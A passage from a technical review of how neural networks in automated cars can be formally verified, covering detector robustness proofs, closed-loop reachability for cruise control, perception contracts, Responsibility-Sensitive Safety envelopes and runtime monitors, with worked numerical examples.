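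Another benchmark, MetaRoom, uses networks that recognise indoor objects. The camera movement its properties allow can be very small, for example 0.01 millimetres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases.

The image benchmarks in the table are the same size in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and most date from 2022 or 2023. Better scores on them show that tools are improving on fixed problems, not that verifiers can handle larger perception networks each year. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and also found persistent gaps in scaling to large, complex models and in real-world validation.

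### Why perception networks are hard to verify

Perception networks can leave a verifier with a huge number of undecided ReLUs, meaning ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. In 2024, researchers at Airbus and the French research institute ONERA verified a runway detector with only six layers of weights. By its published design, it has about 918,000 ReLUs, because it applies small filters all over a 256 by 256 image. If noise left 1% of them undecided, there would be about 2⁹²⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. More noise leaves more ReLUs undecided and loosens the bound on each one, and this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

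Transformers create a different difficulty because their central operation, attention, multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the image. Suppose a and b each lie between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the best linear bounds only place it between 0 and 0.5. Splitting the ranges also helps less than it does with a ReLU, which becomes exactly linear after one split at zero, because a product remains curved after any number of splits.

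The number of products grows with the square of the number of patches the transformer cuts the image into. A 32 by 32 image cut into 8-pixel patches has 16 patches, so attention compares 256 pairs. A 640 by 640 image cut into 16-pixel patches has 1,600 patches and 2.56 million pairs, and the network repeats the comparison several times in every layer.

A detector also returns a list of boxes instead of one label. *LipSSD* (2026) points out that a certificate must account for an object's class, the position of its box, the matching of boxes to objects, and post-processing. The usual post-processing step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes other boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

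This step can delete a real pedestrian's box. Suppose two pedestrians walk side by side, and their boxes are each 20 pixels wide and 60 high, with left edges seven pixels apart. The boxes' intersection over union (IoU) is 780/1,620, or 0.48. If the detector deletes one of any two boxes whose IoU exceeds 0.5, it keeps both. If noise moves one box a single pixel closer to the other, the IoU rises to 840/1,560, or 0.54, and the detector deletes one of them.

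### Proving that a box stays in place

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, describe how the Airbus and ONERA team set up a proof for a detector that reports one object. The predicted box must keep an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box for every permitted change to the image. The method has two steps:

1. An existing verifier computes a lowest and a highest position for each edge of the predicted box.
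2. A second algorithm computes the lowest IoU that any box within those limits could have.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 20 pixels wide and 60 high, and the first step shows that each predicted edge stays within two pixels of the true one. IoU falls as any edge moves away from its true position, so the worst box has every edge at one of its limits. Here that is the smallest box, 16 by 56 pixels, which has an IoU of 896/1,200, or about 0.75, so the property holds.

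Plain interval arithmetic would miss this. It would give a shared area of at least 896 square pixels and a predicted box of at most 1,536, so its lower bound on the IoU would be 896 / (1,200 + 1,536 − 896) = 0.49, just below the threshold. That bound combines the smallest overlap with the largest box, although no single box has both.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 40 synthetic images of a runway in Reykjavík. With the best verifier for the first step, they certified these shares of the boxes:

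| Noise per pixel | Interval arithmetic for IoU | Exact bound on IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25% | 97% |
| 0.0006 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 28% |

The exact bound makes a large difference, but the noise is only 0.0004, a tenth of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Pixels in an ordinary 8-bit image can change only by whole levels, so the certified set contains no other 8-bit image. The team got further with brightness, where all pixels change together, and certified 67% of the boxes for a shift of 0.008, about two grey levels.

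The 0.5 threshold is also lenient for a car. A box with the right width but only half the person's height passes, and a distance estimated from the height of that box would be twice the true distance.

Cohen and colleagues found that the detector was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. Distant pedestrians may cause the same problem, because a one-pixel error reduces the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one.

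### From toy detectors to YOLOv3

The Airbus network outputs only four coordinates. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to versions of the established detectors SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. These networks start from preset boxes, called anchors, and predict how far to shift and stretch each one.

Brückner and colleagues therefore bound the centre, width and height of the box instead of its four edges. Suppose the true box runs from 100 to 120 pixels across, and the network places the centre between 108 and 112 and the width between 18 and 22. The left edge then lies between 97 and 103 and the right edge between 117 and 123. Bounding the edges separately would allow a box only 14 pixels wide, which the network cannot produce. If the top and bottom edges are exact, the worst-case IoU is 0.70 when the left and right edges are bounded separately, but 0.81 when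 the centre and width are bounded instead.

The algorithm finds the exact worst case by checking at most 169 candidate points. It also accounts for uncertainty about which box the detector will choose. If one box has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the detector could choose either, so both must pass.

Brückner and colleagues' method found a failure in a YOLOv3 runway detector, where a small change to the image reduced the IoU from 0.89 to 0.11. But the proofs required several simplifications. They replaced one type of layer with one that is easier to verify, used random samples of 50 correctly handled images per data set, and considered only images with one object, so the method doesn't cover two pedestrians side by side. A proof can take minutes per image, and newer YOLO versions contain attention or other components that remain very difficult for verifiers.

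*LipSSD*, which appeared four months later, still concludes that formal verification does not apply to large detection models and data sets. That seems fair for complete detectors on real street scenes, although *IoUCert* shows that verifiers can now handle important parts of their design.

### Segmentation, transformers and lidar

Segmentation networks assign a label to every pixel, such as road or pavement. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a U-Net, a common segmentation network, that locates the corners of a runway after a detector has found it. The verifier could certify all the test images only for noise of up to 10⁻⁸ per pixel, about 1/400,000 of one grey level. The segmentation network therefore limits what a proof about both networks can cover, since the detector tolerated noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

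For transformers, the best evidence is the competition benchmark in the table above. Its two networks have two and three layers and label only about 60% of small photographs correctly. The benchmark excludes cases that a simple method could prove and those with known counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the remaining cases within 100 seconds each. A tool called ACT reported all 200 as proved, but false proofs would be hard to detect because the benchmark has no known counterexamples. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as these networks.

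Researchers have used randomized smoothing to certify large detectors that combine camera images with lidar points. They add different amounts of noise to the two kinds of data, divide the range of a change such as a rotation into small steps, and derive probabilistic guarantees on detection and IoU for the smoothed detector.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Like ordinary training, certified training reduces the network's errors on the training images. It also computes bounds on the network's outputs for all images within ε of each training image, as a verifier would, and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. The resulting network has fewer undecided ReLUs and tighter bounds, but it is usually less accurate on ordinary images.

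The six networks in α,β-CROWN's 1,000-second trial came from certified training. Ladner and colleagues give their accuracy, shown here for four of them:

| Data and noise | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
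| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the Liverpool reliability experiments labelled 91.5% of test images correctly, and better ones exceed 95%. Accuracy with certified training is about eight percentage points below that 91.5% for noise of two grey levels, and 34 points below it for noise of eight. The networks differ in design, so this is only a rough comparison.

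A wider network is more accurate but harder to verify. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, the wider CIFAR-10 network would reach 74.6% robust accuracy and the narrower one 72.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but an assessor would see a lower proved robust accuracy for it.

A pedestrian detector could hardly tolerate such losses in accuracy. SMIRK, for example, has to reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres. The losses also come from training against noise that is much smaller than the changes caused by fog or a moving camera. If certified training makes the detector miss more people in ordinary images, it could increase the risk to pedestrians even as the number of proofs rises.

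### Verifying part of the system

Another option is to verify only a small network that uses the large network's output. In a language-processing example from the competition, a large model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs decides from those numbers whether, for instance, a user is asking if the speaker is a robot. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 cases.

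For each sentence, that benchmark's input set is the smallest box containing several rewordings of the sentence, converted into numbers. The proof covers everything in that box, but another rewording might fall outside it. The same limit would apply if engineers verified only the last layers of a pedestrian detector. They could prove that the detector reports a pedestrian for every set of internal values in some region, but not that every image of a person in fog produces values in that region.

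Engineers can also keep the whole network and reduce its inputs with an image generator. In one competition benchmark, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 cases, proving eight and finding counterexamples in 12. As with the steering networks, such proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce.

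### Probabilistic guarantees for full-size detectors

Probabilistic methods come closest to the detectors in cars, because they need to run a network but not analyse its layers. Median smoothing, a variant of randomized smoothing, takes the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then for any other image within a distance R, the median lies between two percentiles of the coordinates from the original image's noisy copies:

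Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For R = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the left edge of a pedestrian's box is at 98 pixels at the 31st percentile and 101 pixels at the 69th, the median edge stays within that range for every image within distance R. Estimating the percentiles by sampling adds a small chance of error.

The main drawback is computing time. With 1,000 copies per image and ten images per second, the car would have to run its detector 10,000 times per second. *LipSSD* describes such methods as hard to deploy where a detector must respond quickly.

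In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) leave the detector unchanged and do the sampling before deployment. They estimate the range of the network's outputs under random changes to the image, then formally verify non-maximum suppression for all outputs in that range. If the result is too loose, they refine it. They check that small changes to the image do not make an object disappear, which addresses missed pedestrians. The method works on YOLO models of practical size and needs far fewer samples than earlier probabilistic methods.

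This proof is exact for the post-processing code but statistical for the network, so its result depends on the chosen distribution of changes. An engineer could use the result in a failure-rate calculation like BMW's only after showing that real changes on the road follow a similar distribution.

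## Can a car with a neural network controller be proved safe as a whole?

Verifiers can often bound the commands of a small network that controls speed or steering, but this does not prove that the car is safe. Each command changes the speed and distance that the network receives next, so a safety proof has to cover the whole loop of network, vehicle and traffic.

### Following every possible path

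Closed-loop reachability does this by tracking sets of vehicle states over time. The verifier starts with every state the car might be in and repeats three steps for each control period, the time between two decisions:

1. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the set.
2. Bound the motion that these commands can produce until the next decision.
3. Use the resulting set of states as the start of the next period.

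If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the car cannot reach one within the time covered.

Each step overestimates a little, and the next step starts from that overestimate. Suppose e is the car's speed minus its set speed, and every 0.5 seconds the network commands an acceleration of −e. A car that is 1 m/s too fast brakes at 1 m/s², so each decision halves the error. After ten decisions, an error of up to 1 m/s shrinks to at most about 0.001 m/s.

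Interval arithmetic, by contrast, bounds both e and the command between −1 and 1, so after one period e could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. This range includes cases where the car is too fast and still accelerates, which the network would never command. The range grows by half in every period and reaches ±58 m/s after ten periods, or five seconds. If the network decides every 0.1 seconds instead, the bound after five seconds is even wider, at ±117 m/s.

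Linear bounds avoid most of this growth because they preserve how the command depends on the state. If they place the command within 0.05 m/s² of −e, then with a decision every 0.1 seconds the new error is 0.9e, give or take 0.005 m/s. These extra terms never add up to more than 0.05 m/s, however many periods follow.

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how current tools handle harder problems in a yearly friendly competition for verifying controlled physical systems. In a spacecraft docking problem, the simulated paths looked stable, but the reachable set that the tool CORA computed "explodes over time", so CORA could not decide. Splitting the starting set into smaller parts can help. For a small drone, the tool CROWN-Reach proved the property after splitting the set into 1,024 parts, which took 58 minutes.

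### The cruise control benchmark

One ARCH-COMP problem is adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a set speed but keeps its distance from the car ahead. The model describes each car by its position x, speed v and acceleration a:

x′ = v, v′ = a, a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

A prime denotes a rate of change, and c is the commanded acceleration. The car follows a new command with a lag of about half a second, and the last term is air drag. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and decides every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference between the two cars' speeds.

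| Starting range | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 m | 10 to 11 m |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 m/s | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the following car's speed. At 30 m/s that is 52 metres.

All four tools in the 2026 competition proved this, in between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. The fastest, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so it proved the property for a slightly different car. The same difference changed the result on an inverted pendulum, where the other three tools proved that the controller works with a decision every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found that it fails with continuous control. Manzanas Lopez et al. (2025) reported the same kind of disagreement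 in the previous year's competition.

The benchmark is a weak test of a cruise controller because a five-second proof cannot distinguish a good controller from one that never reacts. The starting distance is at least 79 metres, and the lead car still travels at about 23 m/s after five seconds. If the following car ignored it and held 30.2 m/s, the distance at that point would still be about 67 metres, above the required 52. The distance would fall below the requirement only after about 6.6 seconds, and the cars would collide after about ten.

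A proof that covers a few seconds extends to unlimited time if every state at the end lies inside the starting set, since the same proof then applies to the next few seconds, and so on. That does not work here, because by the end the lead car is much slower than in any starting state.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the same benchmark with a simpler model of time, which updates the state at fixed intervals as though speed and acceleration stayed constant in between. The error is small but not always negligible. For a car that brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s², a model with 0.1-second intervals overestimates the true stopping distance of 90 metres by 1.5 metres.

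### Proofs for unlimited time

A driver may use cruise control for hours, so a safety argument needs a guarantee that holds for a trip of any length. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) get one by first proving that a control rule is safe and then proving that the network always follows it.

In their cruise control model, the lead car drives at constant speed. Let p be the distance to it, w the speed at which the following car closes in, and B its strongest braking. Braking away the closing speed takes a distance of w²/(2B), so a crash is avoidable as long as p is above zero and:

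p ≥ w²/(2B)

The rule always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration only if the car will not touch the lead car before the next decision, at most T seconds later, and will still meet this condition then. Suppose B is 5 m/s², T is 0.1 seconds and the car is closing at 10 m/s, so it needs a gap of 10 metres. At 12 metres it may coast, because 11 metres will remain. At 10.5 metres it must brake, because coasting would leave only 9.5 metres.

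The proof that this rule is safe works by induction. The condition holds at the start, and every permitted decision preserves it, so it holds after any number of decisions. Engineers can write this argument for continuous motion in differential dynamic logic, the formal language also used by the highway study in the section on German projects, and check it with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They need to do this only once, because the rule does not depend on the network.

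For the second part, software turns the rule into a formula for the accelerations permitted at each distance and closing speed. A verifier then checks that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state from which a crash is avoidable. The property involves only a single run of the network, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the car through time, and no overestimate can build up.

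The formula contains squared terms, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, bounds each curve with straight lines, passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, and checks any counterexample against the exact formula.

They tried this on a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs and found that it gave unsafe commands for about 3% of inputs, some of which led to crashes in simulation. They then trained it further, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, N³V proved the network safe except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake would have to take over. The check took about two minutes.

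Teuber and colleagues also ran four reachability tools on the retrained network, on 0.009% of the states that N³V had covered. Only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. They then tried to show with that tool that no path ever leaves the set of states from which a crash is avoidable. With some settings, the tool "verified" even the original, unsafe network, because the approximation left out states near the edge of the set, where most of the failures were.

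The comparison is somewhat unfair to reachability tools, which solve the ARCH-COMP benchmark in seconds. Teuber and colleagues set maximum braking and acceleration to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is roughly ten times what a road car can do. A car closing at 20 m/s would need only 2 metres to brake, compared with 25 metres at a realistic 8 m/s². The rule holds for any braking strength, but a network for a real car would have to be retrained and checked again.

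### When the lead car brakes

The assumption of a constant-speed lead car is more serious. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, and the rule accepts a distance of one metre. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* removes this assumption and lets the other car brake at any moment. The following car must be able to stop at least a car length L behind the point where the lead car would stop:

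x + v²/(2b) + L < x_lead + v_lead²/(2B)

Here b is the minimum braking that the following car is guaranteed to achieve, and B is the maximum braking of the lead car. With both cars at 30 m/s, b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and L = 5 metres, the positions must differ by at least 39 metres, plus an allowance for the time until the next decision.

The researchers proved this rule safe for unlimited time, but neither of their two trained networks followed it. The verifier returned 14,917 regions of unsafe commands for the first network. That network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs in which the lead car braked hard, although every run started from a state in which a crash was avoidable. The simulated cars it had trained with rarely braked hard.

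During the second network's training, the other cars had a 15% chance per control period of starting an emergency stop. The trained network then completed 1,000 test runs with a braking lead car without a crash. At 95% confidence, that would put the failure rate below 0.3% for starting states drawn as in the test. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 crashes with a braking lead car. Both results can be correct if random starting states seldom fall in those regions, but a car on the road may encounter them more often than the test did.

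The study also shows how a proof can fail to apply because the specification doesn't match the car being controlled. In the written specification, "brake" always slowed a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s when told to brake. The researchers had to train new networks with a different setting before their proof could apply. Even then, the simulator's coarse time steps produced a few crashes under full braking, which the proof had ruled out.

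### Adding a camera

All these proofs assume that the controller knows the exact distance and speed. If a camera network supplies them, the proof also has to cover its errors. A perception contract is a bound on those errors, stated as a set M(x) of permitted measurements for each true state x. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give it two conditions:

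- **Conformance:** for every state and environment considered, the measurement that the perception system returns lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every measurement in M(x), the controller's command keeps the car within a set of safe states.

If both hold, the car stays safe indefinitely. Suppose a car needs 10 metres to brake and its controller brakes at a measured distance of 12 metres. Ignoring the delay between decisions, the controller can tolerate measurements up to 2 metres too long. The contract would then require the camera system never to overestimate the distance by more than 2 metres when the car is this close.

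The correctness condition contains no images, so ordinary verification tools can prove it. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues did this in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) for a simulated electric vehicle that keeps its lane with a camera. The vehicle had to stay within two metres of the lane centre. The LaneNet network detected the lane markings, and the software used them to estimate the vehicle's distance from the centre and its heading.

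Hsieh and colleagues used regression to find the systematic bias in these estimates. They then computed the largest deviation from the corrected value that the steering program could tolerate, and checked the program together with this bound using CBMC, a verifier for C code. The proof shows how accurate perception has to be, but not that LaneNet is that accurate. To test LaneNet, they measured the share of its estimates in simulated scenes that fell within the bound. The share exceeded 90% in the best settings, but the match was poor in some parts of the lane. They warn against reading this share as a probability of safety, because they sampled the scenes uniformly rather than as a vehicle would encounter them.

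Miao and colleagues apply the idea to cruise control combined with lane keeping. They tested three controllers on three simulated roads in six kinds of weather, 54 scenarios in all. Every scenario ended safely when the controllers used exact measurements, but only the nine in clear weather did when they used camera-based perception. In the other 45, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

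They then used the contract in reverse, training a second network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and measurements to estimate which true states could have produced a given measurement. The controller acts on the most dangerous of these states. This prevented 33 of the 45 failures and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe as long as the true state is always among the estimated states. This assumption held for 91.2% of measurements in their test data, so at ten measurements per second it would fail almost once a second. They traced the remaining 12 failures to measurements where it did not hold. The bound on perception error is an estimate from data, and the guarantee for the whole car depends on how accurate that estimate is.

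*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to landing an aircraft and flying a drone through gates, and uses them to identify conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, replace the measured bound with a proved one. They model how the image shifts as the vehicle moves and compute every state the controller could then reach. Like the proofs about camera motion in the section on safety goals, their proof depends on the image model.

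### Requirements and assumptions

Each kind of proof could support a different safety requirement:

| Proof | Requirement it could support |
|---|---|
| Five-second reachability | Keep the required distance for five seconds after the lead car starts to brake gently |
| Control rule and network check | Never choose a command that makes a crash with the car ahead unavoidable |
| Correctness of a perception contract | Stay in the lane as long as perception errors are within the stated bound |

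The second requirement is the closest to a safety goal, because it covers the whole trip. The contract also gives the perception team a specific error limit derived from vehicle safety, which engineers otherwise struggle to find, as in Hawkins's stop-sign example. The team still has to show by testing that the network stays within the limit.

The assurance argument must then justify the assumptions behind the proofs. The first is the vehicle model. In the example with a braking lead car, worn tyres that cut the guaranteed braking from 5 to 4 m/s² would raise the required distance from 39 to 61 metres. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the guaranteed braking b for the worst tyres, load and road surface in the operational design domain, and this choice affects the result far more than any looseness in the verifier.

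The second assumption is about other drivers. Letting the lead car brake at any moment is much safer than assuming it keeps a constant speed, but it still leaves out cars moving in from the next lane. The highway proof covers a single lane, and its check of the networks also assumes that the cars further ahead are not closing in on one another.

The third is the starting set. Before switching on cruise control, the car can check that it is far enough from the car ahead. But if another car cuts in, the distance can suddenly become too short for any controller to avoid a crash, and the proofs exclude such states. The manufacturer would have to estimate from traffic data how often this happens and include that estimate in the statistical part of the argument, as BMW does with its hazardous scenarios.

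## Can a verified safety envelope replace a proof about the network?

Engineers can put a small conventional program between the network and the car's steering and brakes, and verify that program instead of the network. The network proposes an action, such as a steering command or a path for the next few seconds. The program, called a checker, tests each proposal against a safety envelope, which is a set of actions or states that engineers have defined as safe. It passes on any proposal inside the envelope and replaces any other with a safe action.

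A verified safety envelope can replace a proof about a network that chooses actions, because the car never carries out an action that the envelope's checker has rejected. But for most driving tasks the checker has to know what is ahead, so the envelope cannot replace evidence about a network that perceives the road.

ISO 26262 supports the design through ASIL decomposition, which lets developers split a safety requirement between sufficiently independent elements. If one element meets ASIL D, the other needs only ordinary quality management. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher et al., 2020) puts an ASIL D checker after an unrated motion planner. The planner can then be a neural network that developers retrain without repeating the checker's approval.

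### A limit on steering force

The lane-keeping assistant that Werling and colleagues describe is the simplest case. If u is the steering force that the assistant requests and L is the limit, the checker outputs:

min(max(u, −L), L)

An ordinary verification tool can prove that the limiter's output lies between −L and L for every request u, whatever network produced it. The proof should cover the actual code, because a floating-point request can also be "not a number" (NaN), and a carelessly written limiter lets that value through.

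The limit protects people by giving the driver time to react. If the car has 0.8 metres of room on each side of its lane, it crosses the line in 0.45 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², but takes about 1.3 seconds at 1 m/s². The limiter can therefore carry the ASIL D requirement without using a camera. For the gentler errors that remain, Werling and colleagues suggest a performance target that field tests can demonstrate, such as one failure to keep the lane in 1,000 hours.

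A limiter can block a harmful action but can't detect that a needed one is missing. If the network fails to steer into a bend, it requests zero steering, which is within the limit. Emergency braking has the same problem, because the checker can't prevent a missed pedestrian without information that someone is there, which the network failed to report. Capping the braking force would make ghost braking less dangerous, but it would also weaken the braking for a real pedestrian. A limiter is therefore not enough without an attentive driver, as at Level 3.

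### A safe following distance

When the right action depends on traffic, the envelope has to include the traffic. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind.

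The rule assumes the worst on both sides. The lead car brakes as hard as it can, while the following car accelerates until it reacts and then brakes only as hard as it is sure to manage. The smallest safe distance is:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's strongest acceleration, b is its guaranteed braking, and B is the strongest braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the terms are:

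| Part of the formula | Metres |
|---|---|
| Rear car at constant speed during the response time | 10.0 |
| Extra distance because it accelerates | 0.4 |
| Rear car braking from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −25.0 |
| Safe distance | 43.2 |

When the car in front is more than 43 metres away, the network may choose any speed or acceleration within the car's limits. When it is closer, the network's car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second, and keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the car in front never reverses or brakes harder than B.

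The response time has a large effect on the safe distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers cars that send some of their computing to other machines over a wireless link, which makes the delay longer and more variable. At 20 m/s, increasing the response time from half a second to one second raises the safe distance from 43 to 63 metres. The paper's system allows remote computing only while the traffic situation is safe at the longer response time.

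### Five metres of error

Suppose the perception system overestimates the distance by 5 metres. The checker receives a reading of 43 metres and does not intervene, although the lead car is only 38 metres away. If the lead car now brakes fully and the following car does everything RSS requires, the following car still needs 5 metres more than it has. It hits the stationary lead car at √(2 × 4 × 5) = 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h, even though the checker worked as specified.

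Engineers can add a margin of 5 metres and require 48 metres, which restores the guarantee for distance errors of up to 5 metres. They also need a margin for speed, because overestimating the lead car's speed by 1 m/s shortens the calculated safe distance by 2.6 metres. These margins amount to a perception contract, so the evidence for them has to come from tests. No margin helps if the detector misses the lead car.

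*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of RSS for uncertain perception that accepts an action only if it is safe in every situation consistent with the sensor data. If the lead car may be anywhere from 40 to 50 metres away, the checker must assume 40. The perception system's confidence is then a lower bound on the probability that the action is safe, so the guarantee is statistical again.

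Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one fatality in a billion hours. Like BMW's example with three sensors, the calculation depends on the subsystems failing independently.

### Proofs about the rule itself

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the car-following rule safe. Their proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope. They then derived specific controllers from the envelope and translated them into Python in a way that preserves the proof.

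They also generated monitors that detect when the proof stops applying. Each monitor compares two successive measurements and checks whether the model allows the change between them. If the lead car slows from 20 to 19 m/s in 0.1 seconds, it is braking at 10 m/s², which a model that limits braking to B = 8 m/s² excludes. The monitor would report this, but possibly too late for the following car to avoid a collision.

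Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, so it can treat a following car with better brakes as safe even though it would have hit the lead car before stopping. If the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at only 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the cars need about 2.4 metres. Koopman and colleagues add an equation for this case. The original proof excluded it by assuming that b is smaller than B, and Strauss and Mitsch state that assumption explicitly in their model.

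The RSS proof shows only that the car will not cause an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it. Safety goals under ISO 26262 concern harm regardless of who is to blame, so the proof covers only part of such a goal.

### Checking planned paths while driving

RSS evaluates the current situation, while online verification checks each planned path before the car follows it. Stahl and colleagues require every path to go through their checker, with no other route to the controls. Each planned path comes with an emergency path that ends at a standstill. If the checker rejects either path, the car follows the last emergency path that passed.

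A planned path can be unsafe even if it avoids every obstacle. A bend with a 50-metre radius, taken at 20 m/s, requires a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s². If a wet road allows only 7 m/s², the car slides off. Stahl and colleagues therefore check each path against the available grip as well as for collisions. But they assume that the perception system supplies the correct grip and positions of other vehicles. In their example, a race car received the positions by radio.

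Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed a more complete method, which Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, describes in detail. In each planning cycle, the software does the following:

1. It computes every place that other road users could reach if they obey the traffic rules, allowing for measurement errors. TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) says that it looks three to six seconds ahead.
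2. It searches for a fail-safe path that leaves the planned path as late as possible, avoids all those places, and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
3. If it finds one, the car follows the next part of its plan. Otherwise the car switches to the fail-safe path from the previous cycle.

Pek tested a prototype in a BMW 7 Series on a fenced site in August 2018, in 127 experiments at up to 54 km/h. The real obstacles were foam dummies, and the moving vehicles and pedestrians were simulated. In some experiments, Pek had the planner produce random paths that ignored the obstacle. The fail-safe paths kept the car safe in every experiment, although it strayed up to 2.25 metres from them. Pek notes that such deviations could cause a collision in the worst case.

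Pek also applied the method to three situations recorded in Munich traffic: a left turn, a lane change and a pedestrian who stepped into the road while looking at his phone. The method kept the car safe in the turn and the pedestrian scenario even with a planner that ignored all other traffic. But the model's traffic rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of a passing car, so Pek lifted this rule for the pedestrian in advance. He suggests that another module could decide when to lift it, but that module would have to recognise who is about to step out, which is a perception task.

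Since the checker is only a few thousand lines of code, formal verification for ASIL D seems feasible. Pek's C++ and Python prototype had not been formally verified, and he adds that the hardware would need redundancy.

More recent work applies the same idea to other planners. *SanDRA* (2025) checks the driving decisions of a large language model by computing which states the car can reach while carrying them out and obeying traffic rules, and it always keeps a fail-safe alternative. *Safe-ROS* (2025) adds a formally verified safety function to a robot's unverified controller. Its developers acknowledge that they do not prove how the safety of the whole robot follows from the interaction of the two.

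### Monitors generated from specifications

A checker can also monitor the perception network itself. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for specifying how measured values must behave over time, and generate monitoring code from them. One rule is that any pedestrian within 30 metres must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

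In driving-simulator tests with a YOLOv4 detector, the monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In another 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these. Because this rate is based on only 31 failures, the share the monitor misses could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

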